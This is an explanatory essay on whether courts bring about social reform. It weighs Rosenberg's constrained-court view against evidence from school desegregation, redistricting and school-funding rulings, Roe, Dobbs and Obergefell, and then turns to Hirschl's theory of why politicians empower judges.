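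This limits what his evidence shows about whether courts protect minorities. Fallon's defense of judicial review, for example, relies on a court's power to veto harmful laws, not on its ability to reorganize schools. That veto can also hurt vulnerable people, as it did when the Supreme Court struck down child labor laws.

But even a veto works only if officials and private companies respect it. In 1946 the Supreme Court held that Virginia could not require segregated seating for bus passengers traveling between states, and in 1960 it ruled against segregation in the facilities that served them. In May 1961, fifteen years after the first ruling, thirteen Black and white "Freedom Riders" took ordinary buses south to show that segregation continued. In Alabama, attackers firebombed a bus outside Anniston and beat riders in Birmingham.

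## What do comparisons of places with and without court orders show?

Courts ordered school districts to desegregate in different years, and some districts had much more federal money to lose than others. Researchers have used these differences to separate the effect of court orders from that of federal money, which isn't possible with totals for the whole South.

Economists usually make these comparisons with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a court orders County A to desegregate in 1970, while County B has no order until 1980. The graduation rates below are invented.

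| Black high school graduation rate | 1969 | 1979 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A (order in 1970) | 50% | 62% | +12 |
| County B (no order until 1980) | 48% | 55% | +7 |

County A's rate rose by 12 points, from 50 to 62. County B's rose by 7, from 48 to 55, without a court order, perhaps because incomes were growing in both places. Subtracting County B's change from County A's leaves 5 points, which is the method's estimate of the court's effect. The counties can start at different levels because the method compares only the changes.

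This comparison works only if County A would also have risen by 7 points without the order, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the order, so researchers test the assumption indirectly. They check whether outcomes in the two places were already diverging before the order, and whether people who had already left school, and so couldn't have benefited, also seem to have gained. The assumption would fail if, for example, judges issued their first orders where Black children's prospects were improving fastest anyway.

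### What school boards would pay to stay segregated

*Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) tested whether federal money led Southern school boards to desegregate. The 1965 education act entitled a district to a grant equal to its number of poor children multiplied by half of what its state had recently spent per pupil. A district in Florida could therefore have more money to lose than an equally poor one in Mississippi. Because the two states may also have differed in their attitudes to segregation, the researchers made comparisons within each state. They tested whether poor districts desegregated more, relative to richer districts in the same state, in the states where the gap between their grants was wider.

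The sample was 916 districts in the 1966–67 school year, from every former Confederate state except Texas. The average district stood to lose $277 per pupil in 2007 dollars, about 17 percent of what it had been spending a few years earlier. The threat was credible because officials had already delayed or cut off money to more than a fifth of districts.

Districts desegregated just enough to receive the grant. For every extra $100 per pupil at stake, a district was 8.4 percentage points less likely to have stopped at token desegregation, defined as less than 2 percent of Black students attending school with any white students, and 12.9 points more likely to be at 2 to 6 percent. The money had no clear effect above that level, and federal guidelines probably asked most districts for less than 10 percent that year. The size of the grant did not predict desegregation in 1964, before the program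 existed, which makes it more likely that the money caused the difference.

By this estimate, moving the average district past token desegregation would have taken about $1,200 per pupil, or 72 percent of average spending. White school boards were willing to give up a lot of money to keep their schools segregated. The researchers credit the grants with only a little over a third of districts' progress beyond token desegregation from 1964 to 1966.

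This supports Rosenberg's claim that Congress's money got districts to desegregate when *Brown* had not. In 1966 the median district under a court order had 2.5 percent of its Black students in desegregated schools, compared with 5.6 percent in the median district without one. Some districts had sought a court order because federal officials accepted one as proof that a district qualified for aid. A federal appeals court complained that many of them "had not moved an inch toward desegregation".

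The study gives Rosenberg less support for the years after 1968. Districts with larger grants at stake in 1966 were no less segregated than others in 1968 or 1970. After the Nixon administration stopped enforcing the cutoff in 1969, the share of Black children in mixed schools rose faster than ever. Court supervision was spreading quickly by then, and about half of Southern districts eventually came under an order. But the study may understate what the money achieved, because Congress changed the grant formula in 1967, which rules out the same test for later years, when federal officials demanded much more.

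Judges and officials also relied on each other. The federal guidelines helped courts agree on what counted as an adequate plan, and the Supreme Court drew on them in 1968 when it demanded plans that would work immediately. The grants saved the courts work, since each extra $100 at stake in 1966 made a district about 10 percentage points less likely to be under a court order in 1970.

### What the orders did for Black children

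*Court Ordered Desegregation* (Reber, 2005) found strong evidence that segregation fell once districts carried out their desegregation plans, although white families leaving the districts offset part of the gain. *Desegregation and Black Dropout Rates* (Guryan, 2004) compared the 1970 and 1980 censuses and found that the plans of the 1970s cut Black dropout rates by two to three percentage points over the decade. White dropout rates did not change significantly.

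Johnson (2011), in *Long-run Impacts of School Desegregation & School Quality on Adult Attainments*, used a survey that has followed the same American families since 1968 to see what happened to the children as adults. He studied people born between 1945 and 1970. Some were small children when a court first ordered their district to desegregate, while others had nearly finished school. Black people who spent more of their childhood under an order got more education, earned more, were healthier and were less likely to go to prison. White people's outcomes did not vary with the time they spent under an order. Johnson found a similar pattern when he compared siblings who grew up in the same place but were different ages when the order came.

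The gains grew with the years a child spent under an order and with the extra school spending that followed it, but not clearly with the amount of racial mixing. This suggests that desegregation helped largely by giving Black children access to better-funded schools and smaller classes. Reber's *School Desegregation and Educational Attainment for Blacks* describes how this happened in Louisiana, where integrated schools used new money to raise their spending to the level that only white schools had previously had.

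But money without integration may not have been enough. *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity* reports that the federal grants of the 1960s raised school budgets in the South, and that the extra spending reduced dropout among white students but not Black students.

Johnson's dates are some of the best evidence for the constrained court view. Districts first ordered by a court to desegregate before 1965 took more than ten years on average to carry out a major plan, while those first ordered after 1965 took one or two years. Congress's threat to withhold money is an obvious reason for the change, but the Supreme Court's tougher rulings from 1968 onward probably helped too.

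### A larger test

Johnson had only a few thousand Black respondents, spread over more than 600 school districts, so his estimates are imprecise. Anstreicher, Fletcher and Thompson (2022), in *The Long Run Impacts of Court-Ordered Desegregation*, repeated the analysis with 5.1 million people. They linked census responses to Social Security records, which show where each person was born. They studied 187 large districts that taught 60 percent of the country's Black public school students in 1968.

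The orders had large effects in the South. Black Southerners who were born around the time of the local order, or a few years before it, were about 15 percentage points more likely to finish high school than those who were already 17, and they completed about one more year of education. As adults, they were about 10 points more likely to have a job and earned roughly 30 percent more a year. The orders had no clear effect on college degrees. White Southerners neither gained nor lost noticeably.

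Outside the South, the orders had no measurable effect on Black children's later lives, perhaps partly because they changed the schools less. Researchers often measure segregation by the share of students who would have to change schools to spread both races evenly across a district. Within five years of an order, this share fell by about 30 percentage points in the South and 10 elsewhere. In Southern districts where at least a quarter of students were Black, spending per pupil rose by about 40 percent in the decade after an order, twice the increase in districts with fewer Black students. There was no such difference in the North. White families there could also move more easily to a separate suburban district, or pay for a private school.

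The evidence for parallel trends is good. People aged 17 to 24 at the time of an order were too old to benefit, and their results show no trend. The NAACP's lawyers also tended to sue where they expected to win rather than where children stood to gain most, so the timing of the orders probably had little to do with how fast children's prospects were already improving.

A more technical worry is that the comparison county may already be under an order. Suppose County B in the example had come under an order in 1965, and that 4 of its 7 points were a delayed benefit of that order. Without any orders, both counties would have risen by 3 points, so County A's order added 9 points. Subtracting County B's rise from County A's would still give 5. Economists have recently developed methods that avoid using places already under an order as the comparison. Every Southern county in the sample eventually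 came under one, so Anstreicher and colleagues used two imperfect substitutes, white Southerners and Black people from Northern counties that never had an order. Both gave results close to the original ones. The problem was probably small, because 85 percent of the Southern orders came within three years, 1969 to 1971.

The main analysis covers orders that districts carried out from 1969 onward, when the Civil Rights Act was already in force everywhere, so these results don't show what a court can do alone. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that judges merely followed Congress. Most of the comparisons are between counties in the same state, under the same federal laws, and children still did better where the order came earlier in their lives.

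### What happened when courts lifted the orders?

In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that desegregation orders were never meant to be permanent. Of 480 districts with at least 2,000 students and an order in force that year, 214 had been released by 2010, according to Chalkbeat's *When school districts resegregate, more black and Hispanic students drop out*. The releases came at different times, so researchers can study the effect of ending an order by comparing districts that had been released with those that had not.

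*70 years after Brown v. Board of Education, new research shows rise* (Spector, 2024) describes work by the sociologists Sean Reardon and Ann Owens. In the 100 largest school districts, segregation between white and Black students has increased by 64 percent since 1988, although it remains well below its level of sixty years ago. Neighborhoods in most large districts became less segregated over roughly the same period, so housing can't explain the rise. Reardon and Owens attribute all of the increase from 2000 to 2019 to the end of court orders and the growth of school choice, particularly charter schools. School choice seems to have been the larger cause, according to FutureEd.

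More segregation appears to have harmed some students. Chalkbeat reports that David Liebowitz found that dropout rates among Black and Hispanic students rose immediately and stayed higher after courts lifted desegregation orders. Education Next's *A Noble, Flawed Effort* reports that when Charlotte, North Carolina, abandoned its desegregation plan, researchers found more crime among poor Black male students assigned to mostly minority schools.

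The evidence on health is less consistent. Shen (2018), in *The association between the end of court-ordered school desegregation and preterm births*, used 183,178 birth records and found that preterm births among Black mothers rose by 0.8 percentage points after a district was released from its court order. Schwartz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual and regional differences in the effects of school racial segregation*, found signs that resegregation was particularly harmful in the South, where it happened faster, but they had data on only 1,248 children and 1,053 adults. *The end of court-ordered desegregation and US children's health* studied 8,182 Black children and found that release increased segregation but improved their mental health. This finding is hard to dismiss because the study used the newer methods for staggered release dates.

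Some orders had also stopped mattering long before a judge lifted them. The political scientist Shep Melnick told LA School Report that some districts didn't know they were under a court order. Releasing such a district would change little, so the average effect of release is a poor measure of what actively enforced orders achieved.

### A court that found its own ally

Statistical comparisons can't show how a particular judge overcame resistance. Landsberg's *Enforcing Desegregation* examines a case in Macon County, Alabama, where a federal court began to overcome resistance before Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act.

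In 1963 Black students and parents sued to desegregate the county's twenty public schools, seventeen for Black children and three for white children. The court soon ordered desegregation, but Governor George Wallace and other state officials interfered. The Justice Department had no general power at that time to sue segregated school systems, so the court made it a party to the case, which gave the judges federal lawyers to help enforce their orders.

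A 1964 decree forbade state officials to harass or punish students and teachers at integrated schools, according to the LDF telegram *3-Judge Fed. Ct. Orders End of Segregation in Macon County, Ala. Schools*. It also barred the state from using tuition grants to keep schools segregated and gave the county board a deadline for a detailed plan. The court later responded to Wallace's interference with an unprecedented statewide order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The judges issued it in March 1967, the Supreme Court upheld it, and it became a model for later plans, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Lee v. Macon County Board of Education*.

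Landsberg concludes that the court caused significant social change, and that the obstacles courts face have to be weighed against those everyone else faces. In 1963 Southern senators could block a civil rights bill, but they couldn't stop a judge from inviting the Justice Department into a lawsuit. This answers the claim that courts must wait for allies well, though Rosenberg could fairly reply that the department was still an ally and had to be willing to help. One county also can't show how often other courts could have done the same, and few Black children anywhere in the South were in mixed schools before 1965. Bagley, in *School Desegregation, Law and Order, and Litigating Social Justice in Alabama, 1954-1973*, finds that the Macon litigation was effective against official barriers but did much less to change the beliefs that sustained white resistance.

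### Equal districts, equal money

Courts had more success on their own with electoral districts. In the early 1960s many states had not properly redrawn their legislative districts for decades, although people had moved to the cities. Los Angeles County, with about six million residents, elected one California state senator, as did a district of about 14,000 residents in three mountain counties. Legislators from such sparsely populated districts had no reason to vote for a fairer map. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that both houses of a state legislature must represent people equally, and within a few years states had removed the worst disparities.

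In *Equal Votes, Equal Money* (2002), the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Alan Gerber and James Snyder measured how the rulings changed state spending. Before the rulings, counties with more seats per resident received more money per resident from their state. Afterward, counties that lost seats received a smaller share. The researchers calculated that equal districts shifted about $7 billion a year from counties that had been overrepresented to those that had been underrepresented. Because they compared changes in seats with changes in money within the same states, greater need in the overrepresented counties is unlikely to explain the result.

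No federal agency had to pay the states to comply. A court could stop a state from holding its next election under an illegal map, or draw a new map itself, so it needed cooperation from far fewer people than in a school case. Many politicians also gained from the new districts and had reason to defend them. The rulings closely fit Ely's idea of a judge as referee, but most of the people they helped belonged to an underrepresented majority rather than a minority.

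School funding is a harder test, because a court can declare a system unconstitutional but legislators normally have to provide the money. Federal judges largely stayed out of the issue after the Supreme Court held in 1973, by five votes to four, that the U.S. Constitution does not require a state to fund its school districts equally. Lawyers turned to state constitutions instead, and many state supreme courts ordered reforms.

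*The Effects of School Spending on Educational and Economic Outcomes* (C. Kirabo Jackson, Rucker Johnson and Claudia Persico, 2016) followed a national sample of children born between 1955 and 1985 until 2011. It compared children who had different numbers of school years left when one of those court-ordered reforms arrived. Spending 10 percent more per pupil for all twelve years of school led to 0.31 more years of education, about 7 percent higher wages and a 3.2-percentage-point fall in the yearly risk of poverty in adulthood. Children from poor families gained the most. In a 2024 analysis of 31 studies of school spending, Jackson and Claire Mackevicius found that an extra $1,000 per pupil for four years raised college attendance by 2.8 percentage points on average, so the general finding does not depend on one sample.

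The 2016 study measures how extra money affected children, not how reliably court rulings produced that money. It is also hard to use as evidence for insulating judges from voters, because most state judges face election at some point. The courts that helped poor children in these cases were therefore often elected, while the U.S. Supreme Court, whose justices have life tenure, had declined to act.

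### How much of the constrained court view survives?

Rosenberg was right that early school orders did little in the South, and right about which conditions were missing. The long delays before 1965 and school boards' response to federal grants both support him. His conditions also predict much of the later success, since they include outsiders rewarding compliance or punishing defiance.

His broader conclusion, that courts can almost never produce significant social reform, is harder to defend. High school completion rose 15 points across the South's large districts, which meets his own standard of bringing basic goods to a large group who lacked them, at least within that region. Congress made the orders enforceable, but the differences between counties show that the orders then had large effects of their own. Redistricting suggests that courts need less help when judges can carry out the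 remedy themselves. In the North, however, Black children's education and earnings did not measurably improve, even though many districts carried out their orders and segregation fell.

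## What did the abortion and same-sex marriage rulings change?

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a woman's right to have an abortion, overriding the laws of nearly every state. Rosenberg counts the ruling as a real but limited success. Private clinics could provide abortions where hospitals would not, so opponents had fewer ways to block the ruling than they had with *Brown*.

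Rosenberg doubts that *Roe* began the change, though. He points out that American doctors performed nearly 600,000 legal abortions in 1972, the year before the ruling, and that eighteen states had already relaxed their laws. According to Dixon's summary of his data, the number had been rising for two or three years before *Roe* and kept rising for about two decades afterward. Legal abortion also remained much more common in liberal states than in conservative ones, where a national right should have made the most difference. Rosenberg finds it "quite plausible" that abortion would be at least as available today if the Court had never decided *Roe*.

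The figures don't fully support that last claim. The Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, puts the peak at just over 1.6 million abortions in 1990, so most of the growth came after the ruling. The states that had acted by 1972 were presumably the most willing. That November, voters in Michigan and North Dakota rejected legalization by wide margins, and New York had kept its liberal law that spring only because the governor vetoed a repeal.

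A national total also doesn't show how far women had to travel, because it counts an abortion near home the same as one that required a flight to New York. According to the Centers for Disease Control, about 44 percent of women who had a legal abortion in 1972 left their home state to get it, compared with about 13 percent in 1974.

### The test that *Dobbs* provided

*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) overruled *Roe* and let states ban abortion. Before the ruling, Rosenberg wrote that overruling *Roe* would test his theory. Even in the worst case for supporters of abortion rights, he expected "only a modest decline" in legal abortions in the long run, because many states would keep abortion legal, demand would remain, and clinics would have a financial reason to meet it. He added that hundreds of thousands of women already had to travel long distances under *Roe*.

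At the end of 2025, thirteen states banned nearly all abortions and six more banned them after six or twelve weeks of pregnancy. The monthly averages below come from the Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026), a count based on reports from clinics and other providers. The other figures come from the Guttmacher Institute.

| Year | Abortions per month, national average | People who crossed state lines for an abortion | Telehealth abortions in states with total bans |
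|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (April–December) | 77,560 | – | – |
| 2023 | 85,780 | about 170,000 | – |
| 2024 | 92,400 | 154,000 | 74,000 |
| 2025 | 93,900 | 142,000 | 91,000 |

The two organizations' separate estimates for 2025 are almost the same, at about 1.13 million abortions, the most since 2009. The monthly average has risen by about a fifth since 2022, although Rosenberg predicted a modest fall.

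The true increase may be smaller. The Society of Family Planning estimated 22 percent of the abortions in its 2025 total because some providers did not report. Neither organization counts pills that people order from foreign websites, so part of the measured increase may come from people who switched from those websites to American clinicians. The error would have to be large, though, for abortions to have fallen.

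Telehealth, in which a clinician consults remotely and mails the patient abortion pills, explains much of this. Its share of all abortions rose from 5 percent in April 2022 to 29 percent in December 2025. Eight states have "shield laws" that protect their clinicians even when the patient lives in a state with a ban. Clinicians began mailing pills under these laws in July 2023, and by December 2025 they were providing nearly 15,000 abortions a month in states that ban abortion or restrict telehealth. As telehealth grew, fewer people had to travel for an abortion. But 62,000 residents of states with total bans still traveled in 2025, more than twice as many as in any year from 2013 to 2020.

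Abortion pills may not remain available by mail. In May 2026 a federal appeals court banned mailing mifepristone, one of the two drugs usually taken together, but the Supreme Court temporarily blocked the order. Angel Foster, who runs a Massachusetts service that mails pills to some 3,500 patients a month, told NPR (2026) that she let her patients choose between a refund, waiting, or receiving only the second drug, which may be less effective alone and can be more painful. Most wanted the second drug. In September the appeals court heard arguments in a case that could decide whether mailing mifepristone remains legal, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court hears arguments* (2026).

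### Births and infant deaths in states with bans

Birth records show a loss of access that isn't visible in the national total. In *The Effects of the Dobbs Decision on Fertility*, Dench, Pineda-Torres and Myers (2023) found that births rose 2.3 percent more in states with bans than in states without them in the first half of 2023. They used a version of difference-in-differences that gives the most weight to comparison states whose births had previously moved in step with those in the ban states. *An Averaging Alternative to Pre-Trend Testing* (2026) extends the analysis to full years and finds no significant sign that the two groups of states were already diverging. According to the paper, 37 jurisdictions and a few years of data are too few for such a check to prove that the groups would have stayed parallel without the bans.

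*US Abortion Bans and Fertility* (Bell and colleagues, 2025) used records from 2012 onward to predict what the birth rate would have been without the bans. Fourteen states with complete or six-week bans had 60.55 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, compared with a predicted 59.54. The difference was 1.7 percent, or about 22,180 additional births. The increase was 2.4 percent among women on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and about 2 percent among women under 35 and among racial minorities.

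Texas accounts for most of the increase in births. Without Texas, the increase is 0.8 percent, or 6,019 births (Patient Care Online, 2025). Myers told the public radio station WFDD (2023) that Missouri's ban had an effect "very close to zero", while births in Texas rose by more than 5 percent. A resident of St. Louis can cross the river to Illinois, but millions of Texans live hundreds of miles from the nearest abortion clinic. A later study, *The Road Not Taken* (Myers, Dench and Pineda-Torres, 2025), uses counties instead of states to examine how driving distance and the supply of appointments affect a ban's impact. Texas had already banned most abortions in September 2021, nine months before *Dobbs*, so the ruling did not cause all of the state's extra births, although the justices had declined to block the earlier law.

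Infant deaths rose too. The epidemiologist Alison Gemmill and her colleagues estimated in 2025 that infant mortality was 5.6 percent higher than expected in states with bans, or about 478 additional deaths, according to CCPR's *Prof. Alison Gemmill discusses her recent study*. The increases were larger for Black infants and for deaths from congenital anomalies, reports AJMC's *Post-Dobbs Abortion Bans Raised Birth Rates and Strained Food Aid Program* (2026). *State Abortion Restrictions and Infant Mortality in the United States* used different methods and linked complete bans to more deaths in the first four weeks of life, but not consistently to deaths later in the first year. A likely explanation for this pattern is that bans lead some women to carry fetuses with fatal conditions to term.

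### Why the national total can hide this

The extra births are few by national standards. AJMC reports an estimate of 1,210 extra births a month in thirteen states in 2023, while the national monthly average of abortions rose by over 8,000 between 2022 and 2023. The national average can therefore rise because access is easier for patients in New York or Illinois, even when a teenager in Texas has lost access completely.

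Nearly all the babies born in 2023 were conceived before clinicians started mailing abortion pills under shield laws that July, so these studies describe the bans' effect before the main way around them existed. Dench and colleagues, in *A detailed study following key US Supreme Court ruling*, expected that wider access to pills might begin to reduce the effect on births. About 42,000 Texans had telehealth abortions in 2025, up from 12,400 in 2023, according to the Guttmacher Institute. The effect on births may well be smaller now, but only later birth records can show whether it is.

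Pills don't help everyone, because many telehealth services stop at 11 to 14 weeks of pregnancy and some people don't know the services exist. Travel is harder for poor women because it takes money and time, and minors face extra rules. A girl under 18 in Florida who is more than six weeks pregnant and can't involve a parent has no clinic closer than Washington, D.C., because the states in between require parental notice. Charities helped more than 25,000 people with travel and similar costs in 2025, but some paused their support when money ran short.

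Rosenberg predicted that the number of legal abortions would not fall far, and so far he has been right. But he judged *Brown* by what happened to Black children in the South, because that was where the ruling was supposed to change things. Applying the same standard to *Dobbs* means looking at the states with bans. There the ruling ended nearly all in-person abortions and, at least at first, led thousands of women to give birth who would otherwise have had an abortion.

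### What did *Obergefell* add?

*Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) required every state to let same-sex couples marry. About three dozen states already did, and most Americans supported same-sex marriage. Rosenberg concludes that the ruling accelerated an existing trend and, in a passage Dixon quotes, that the Court "brought outliers up to the national standard". The ruling met his conditions for success because the justices had helpful precedents and growing support from the public and elites.

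Three dozen states already allowed same-sex marriage when the Supreme Court ruled in 2015, but voters or legislators had acted in only eleven of them. In the others, courts had struck down the bans, beginning with the Massachusetts high court in 2003 and ending with a rush of federal decisions in 2013 and 2014. Judges had therefore created much of the national standard that the Supreme Court applied to the remaining states. Rising public support probably made those judges bolder and certainly made their rulings easier to defend, so it's hard to say how far legalization would have spread without the courts.

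Officials mostly complied with *Obergefell* at once. Unlike the school cases, it required little of them, since clerks only had to give the usual form to more couples. Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, spent five days in jail for refusing to issue marriage licenses, and her deputies issued them while she was there. Gallup found that 38 percent of same-sex couples who lived together were married just before the ruling and 49 percent were a year later. The share also rose in states that already allowed same-sex marriage, so the ruling can't account for all of the increase. But same-sex couples in Mississippi gained a right that their legislature had shown no sign of granting.

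### Do rulings turn people against the groups they help?

A ruling may also hurt the people it favors by provoking their opponents. Klarman made the best-known version of this argument in 1994, about *Brown*. In his account, some racial moderates could succeed in southern politics before 1954, but *Brown* ended this by making segregation the main issue for white voters. George Wallace lost the 1958 race for governor of Alabama to a candidate with Ku Klux Klan support, then won in 1962 as an uncompromising segregationist. Politicians like Wallace gained votes by cracking down on demonstrators. When television showed police in Birmingham using dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators in 1963, many white northerners began to demand a civil rights law.

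In this account, the backlash eventually helped Black Americans, so *Brown* played a larger role than Rosenberg allows. The account fits the timing, because white Americans' concern about civil rights surged that summer. But it is hard to test, because the demonstrators might have met the same violence without *Brown*.

Rosenberg's own account of the early marriage rulings is bleaker. In 1993 Hawaii's supreme court suggested that the state might have to allow same-sex marriage, and in 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act. After the Massachusetts ruling, thirteen states amended their constitutions in 2004 to ban same-sex marriage. The amendments were harder to repeal than ordinary laws, and some also blocked lesser protections. Michigan's amendment ended health benefits for the same-sex partners of public employees. Dixon notes Rosenberg's evidence that the Republican strategist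 Karl Rove used the issue to bring conservatives to the polls.

Thomas Keck replied in *Beyond Backlash* (2009) that this kind of account neglects what the lawsuits won. Same-sex couples continued to marry in Massachusetts, and over the following years several legislatures created or expanded legal partnerships for them. Connecticut's legislature did so in 2005 without a court order.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "backlash" to mean two different things. One is ordinary people coming to dislike a group more because of a ruling. The other is organized opponents using the ruling to raise money, put measures on the ballot and get their existing supporters to vote. This counter-mobilization can change the law even if nobody changes their mind. Most Americans already opposed same-sex marriage in 2004, so its opponents mainly needed to get the question on the ballot.

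Researchers looking for a backlash in public opinion have mostly not found one. Benjamin Bishin and colleagues, in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016), tested reactions to news about gay rights in online experiments and used the Supreme Court's June 2013 marriage rulings as a natural experiment. Attitudes toward gay people did not worsen among the public as a whole or among the groups that seemed most likely to react badly. Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay, in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization* (2016), used surveys of the same people before and after the 2013 rulings and found that anti-gay attitudes fell most in states that had newly introduced same-sex marriage.

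Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around *Obergefell*. Respondents' own opinions of same-sex marriage did not change, but they came to think that other Americans supported it more. That change could still improve how gay people are treated, because people often act on what they think others accept.

The main exception comes from Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019), who analyzed about a million responses to online tests of anti-gay bias over twelve years. Bias was already falling before states legalized same-sex marriage, and it fell faster afterward. But in the states where same-sex marriage became legal only with *Obergefell*, bias increased after the ruling. This looks like backlash, though the ruling may not be the cause, because the respondents were volunteers and a presidential campaign was under way at the same time.

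Gallup's polls recorded a clearer reaction in 2003, when the Supreme Court struck down state laws against gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas*. The share of Americans who thought gay relationships should be legal fell from 60 percent in May to 48 percent in late July. Public opinion can apparently turn against a group after a ruling, but in this case support had recovered to 59 percent by 2007.

Counter-mobilization is much easier to find. After Iowa's supreme court legalized same-sex marriage in 2009, national conservative groups helped pay for a campaign against three of its justices. All three lost their retention elections in 2010, but same-sex couples could still marry in Iowa. Bishin and colleagues' *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021) argues that what people call backlash usually comes from the leaders of such groups rather than spontaneously from the public.

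Rosenberg cites Ruth Bader Ginsburg's view that *Roe* came too soon and cut short a democratic movement that might have built broader agreement. The ruling probably helped opponents to organize, but the votes of 1972 show that they were already strong. *Dobbs* mobilized supporters of abortion rights, much as Rosenberg had predicted. In August 2022 Kansans voted 59 percent to 41 against removing abortion rights from their constitution. Missouri voters added abortion rights to theirs in 2024, but legal disputes have kept in-person abortions hard to get, and close to 12,000 people left the state for an abortion in 2025.

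### Is a right easier to remove than to create?

Dixon thinks studies of what courts can achieve should pay more attention to rulings that hold reform back. She calls a court "obstructionist" when it blocks new reforms and "regressive" when it helps undo old ones. A single ruling can do both, as the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions did. It forced universities to drop their existing policies and made it harder to adopt new ones.

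*Dobbs* shows how quickly a regressive ruling can take effect. Dixon reports that within a hundred days, 66 clinics in fifteen states had stopped providing abortions. *Brown*, by contrast, had barely changed southern schools after nearly ten years.

But *Dobbs* closed those clinics with the help of state politicians. Thirteen states had already passed "trigger" laws that would ban abortion as soon as the Court allowed it, and their officials were eager to enforce them. States whose politicians supported abortion rights kept abortion legal, and several made it easier to get. Rosenberg's point about allies seems to hold for removing rights as well. Dixon raises this possibility herself, citing the 2021 Texas law that lets private citizens sue people who provide abortions and collect at least $10,000. Rosenberg says courts need this sort of outside incentive. Dixon expects blocking change to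 take some political support, though less than bringing it about.

*Brown* also makes the difference between creating and removing a right look larger than it usually is. *Roe* and *Obergefell* created rights, and both took effect fairly quickly because clinics and couples were keen to use them and officials mostly had to stop interfering. A ruling's effect probably depends more on whether it needs the cooperation of people who object to it. Creating a right sometimes requires that cooperation, but removing one seldom does, because it frees officials who already want to act and leaves everyone else to find a way around them. On this reasoning, courts can take a protection away more easily than they can create one, but *Dobbs* is only one case, and shield laws have already reduced its effect.

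A right that depends on judges is less secure than it may appear. *Roe* lasted 49 years, and five justices were enough to overrule it. Congress responded later in 2022 with a law that requires the federal government and every state to recognize same-sex marriages that were valid where they took place. If the Court overruled *Obergefell*, that law would still apply, but states could again refuse to marry same-sex couples.

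## Why do politicians give power to judges?

Courts can strike down laws only if politicians create that power or at least tolerate it. Their willingness to do so is odd, because judges then use the power against politicians' own laws. Yet the practice has spread quickly. Leslie Goldstein writes in *From Democracy to Juristocracy* (2004) that in 1942 only the United States and Norway had a court that could strike down national laws. Ginsburg and Versteeg report in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three quarters of current constitutions give some body, usually a court, the power to review laws.

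Politicians' reasons for giving power to judges matter to the claim that courts protect minorities and rights. Politicians who wanted to protect vulnerable people would presumably look for judges willing to do so, but those who wanted to protect themselves might look for quite different qualities in a judge.

### Democracy, rights and self-restraint

Ran Hirschl (2004), in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, finds most of the usual explanations too flattering. The simplest, that courts gained power because democracy spread, is incomplete. Many countries in southern Europe, Latin America and eastern Europe did create stronger courts when they became democracies, and a democracy needs someone to settle disputes about its rules. But the spread of democracy can't explain why some new democracies created much stronger courts than others, or why Canada and New Zealand, which had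 been democracies for generations, also strengthened their courts.

Another explanation is that democracies learned from the Second World War to value human rights and distrust majorities. A related explanation is that voters know they may panic in a future crisis, so in calmer times they adopt a bill of rights that gives judges the power to restrain them.

Hirschl objects that none of these ideas can explain the timing. He asks why Canadians waited until 1982 if they adopted a bill of rights because of the lessons of the war, and why Israel acted in 1992 and Britain in 1998 rather than a decade earlier. He adds that Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands have respected individual freedom at least as well as most countries while showing little enthusiasm for American-style judicial review. He raises a similar objection to the economic theory that governments empower judges to reassure investors,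 since many countries grew rich without empowering judges.

The timing objection shows that these explanations are incomplete, but not that they are wrong. Support for rights could grow slowly for decades and become law only when some event gives politicians a reason to act.

### How hegemonic preservation works

Constitutionalization means placing rights in a constitution or basic law and giving courts the power to enforce them. Hirschl calls his own explanation for it "hegemonic preservation". A group that has long dominated a country's politics starts losing ground in elections to people it could once ignore. It still has enough votes in parliament to change the rules, and it has more in common with the judges than its rivals do, so it moves the questions it cares about from parliament to the courts. The new limits apply to the old elite too, but it expects them to constrain its rivals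 more.

Three groups gain from this:

- **Politicians** from the old elite protect their policies from future majorities. They can also leave judges to take the blame on questions where any answer loses votes, such as abortion in the United States or who counts as a Jew in Israel.
- **Business leaders** gain rights to property, trade and choice of occupation, which they can use against regulation and collective bargaining.
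- **Senior judges** gain influence at home and a reputation abroad.

Business leaders and judges nearly always want these things, so their wishes can't explain why a reform happens in a particular year. Hirschl explains the timing by changes in the position of politicians, who normally have the most to lose from a strong court.

The strategy is only attractive if the elite can rely on the courts. Hirschl (2000), in *Looking Sideways, Looking Backwards, Looking Forwards*, expects it when three conditions hold:

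1. The public regards judges as professional and impartial.
2. The elite largely controls who becomes a judge.
3. The courts' rulings predictably match the elite's values and policies.

The conditions conflict somewhat. If a court sides with one part of society too predictably, it will eventually lose its reputation for impartiality, and the strategy will stop working.

### Four countries

Hirschl tests the theory on South Africa, Israel, Canada and New Zealand. He considers the last three especially useful because their political systems did not otherwise change when they empowered their courts. All three also had deep social divisions and a British tradition in which courts could not overrule parliament.

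His evidence of motive is strongest for **South Africa**. The National Party, which ran the apartheid system of white rule, had opposed judicial review for decades. A 1958 law barred courts from questioning the validity of acts of parliament. In 1984 the justice minister still said that a bill of rights would be inconsistent with the political and religious tradition of Afrikaners, the white group that dominated the party. By April 1986, as apartheid was becoming impossible to sustain by force, the minister had asked the Law Commission to study the protection of "group and human rights". The commission, which had no black members, recommended a bill of rights and warned against "the dictatorship of a democratic majority". President F.W. de Klerk accepted the idea in 1990.

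The party also wanted rights to protect people from the state but not from each other. Under its 1993 draft, a worker could not have used them to sue an employer. In the negotiations the party pressed for strong property rights and a narrow right to strike, and it won on property. Its chief negotiator said afterward that "we got what we wanted", referring to individual rights and a constitutional court.

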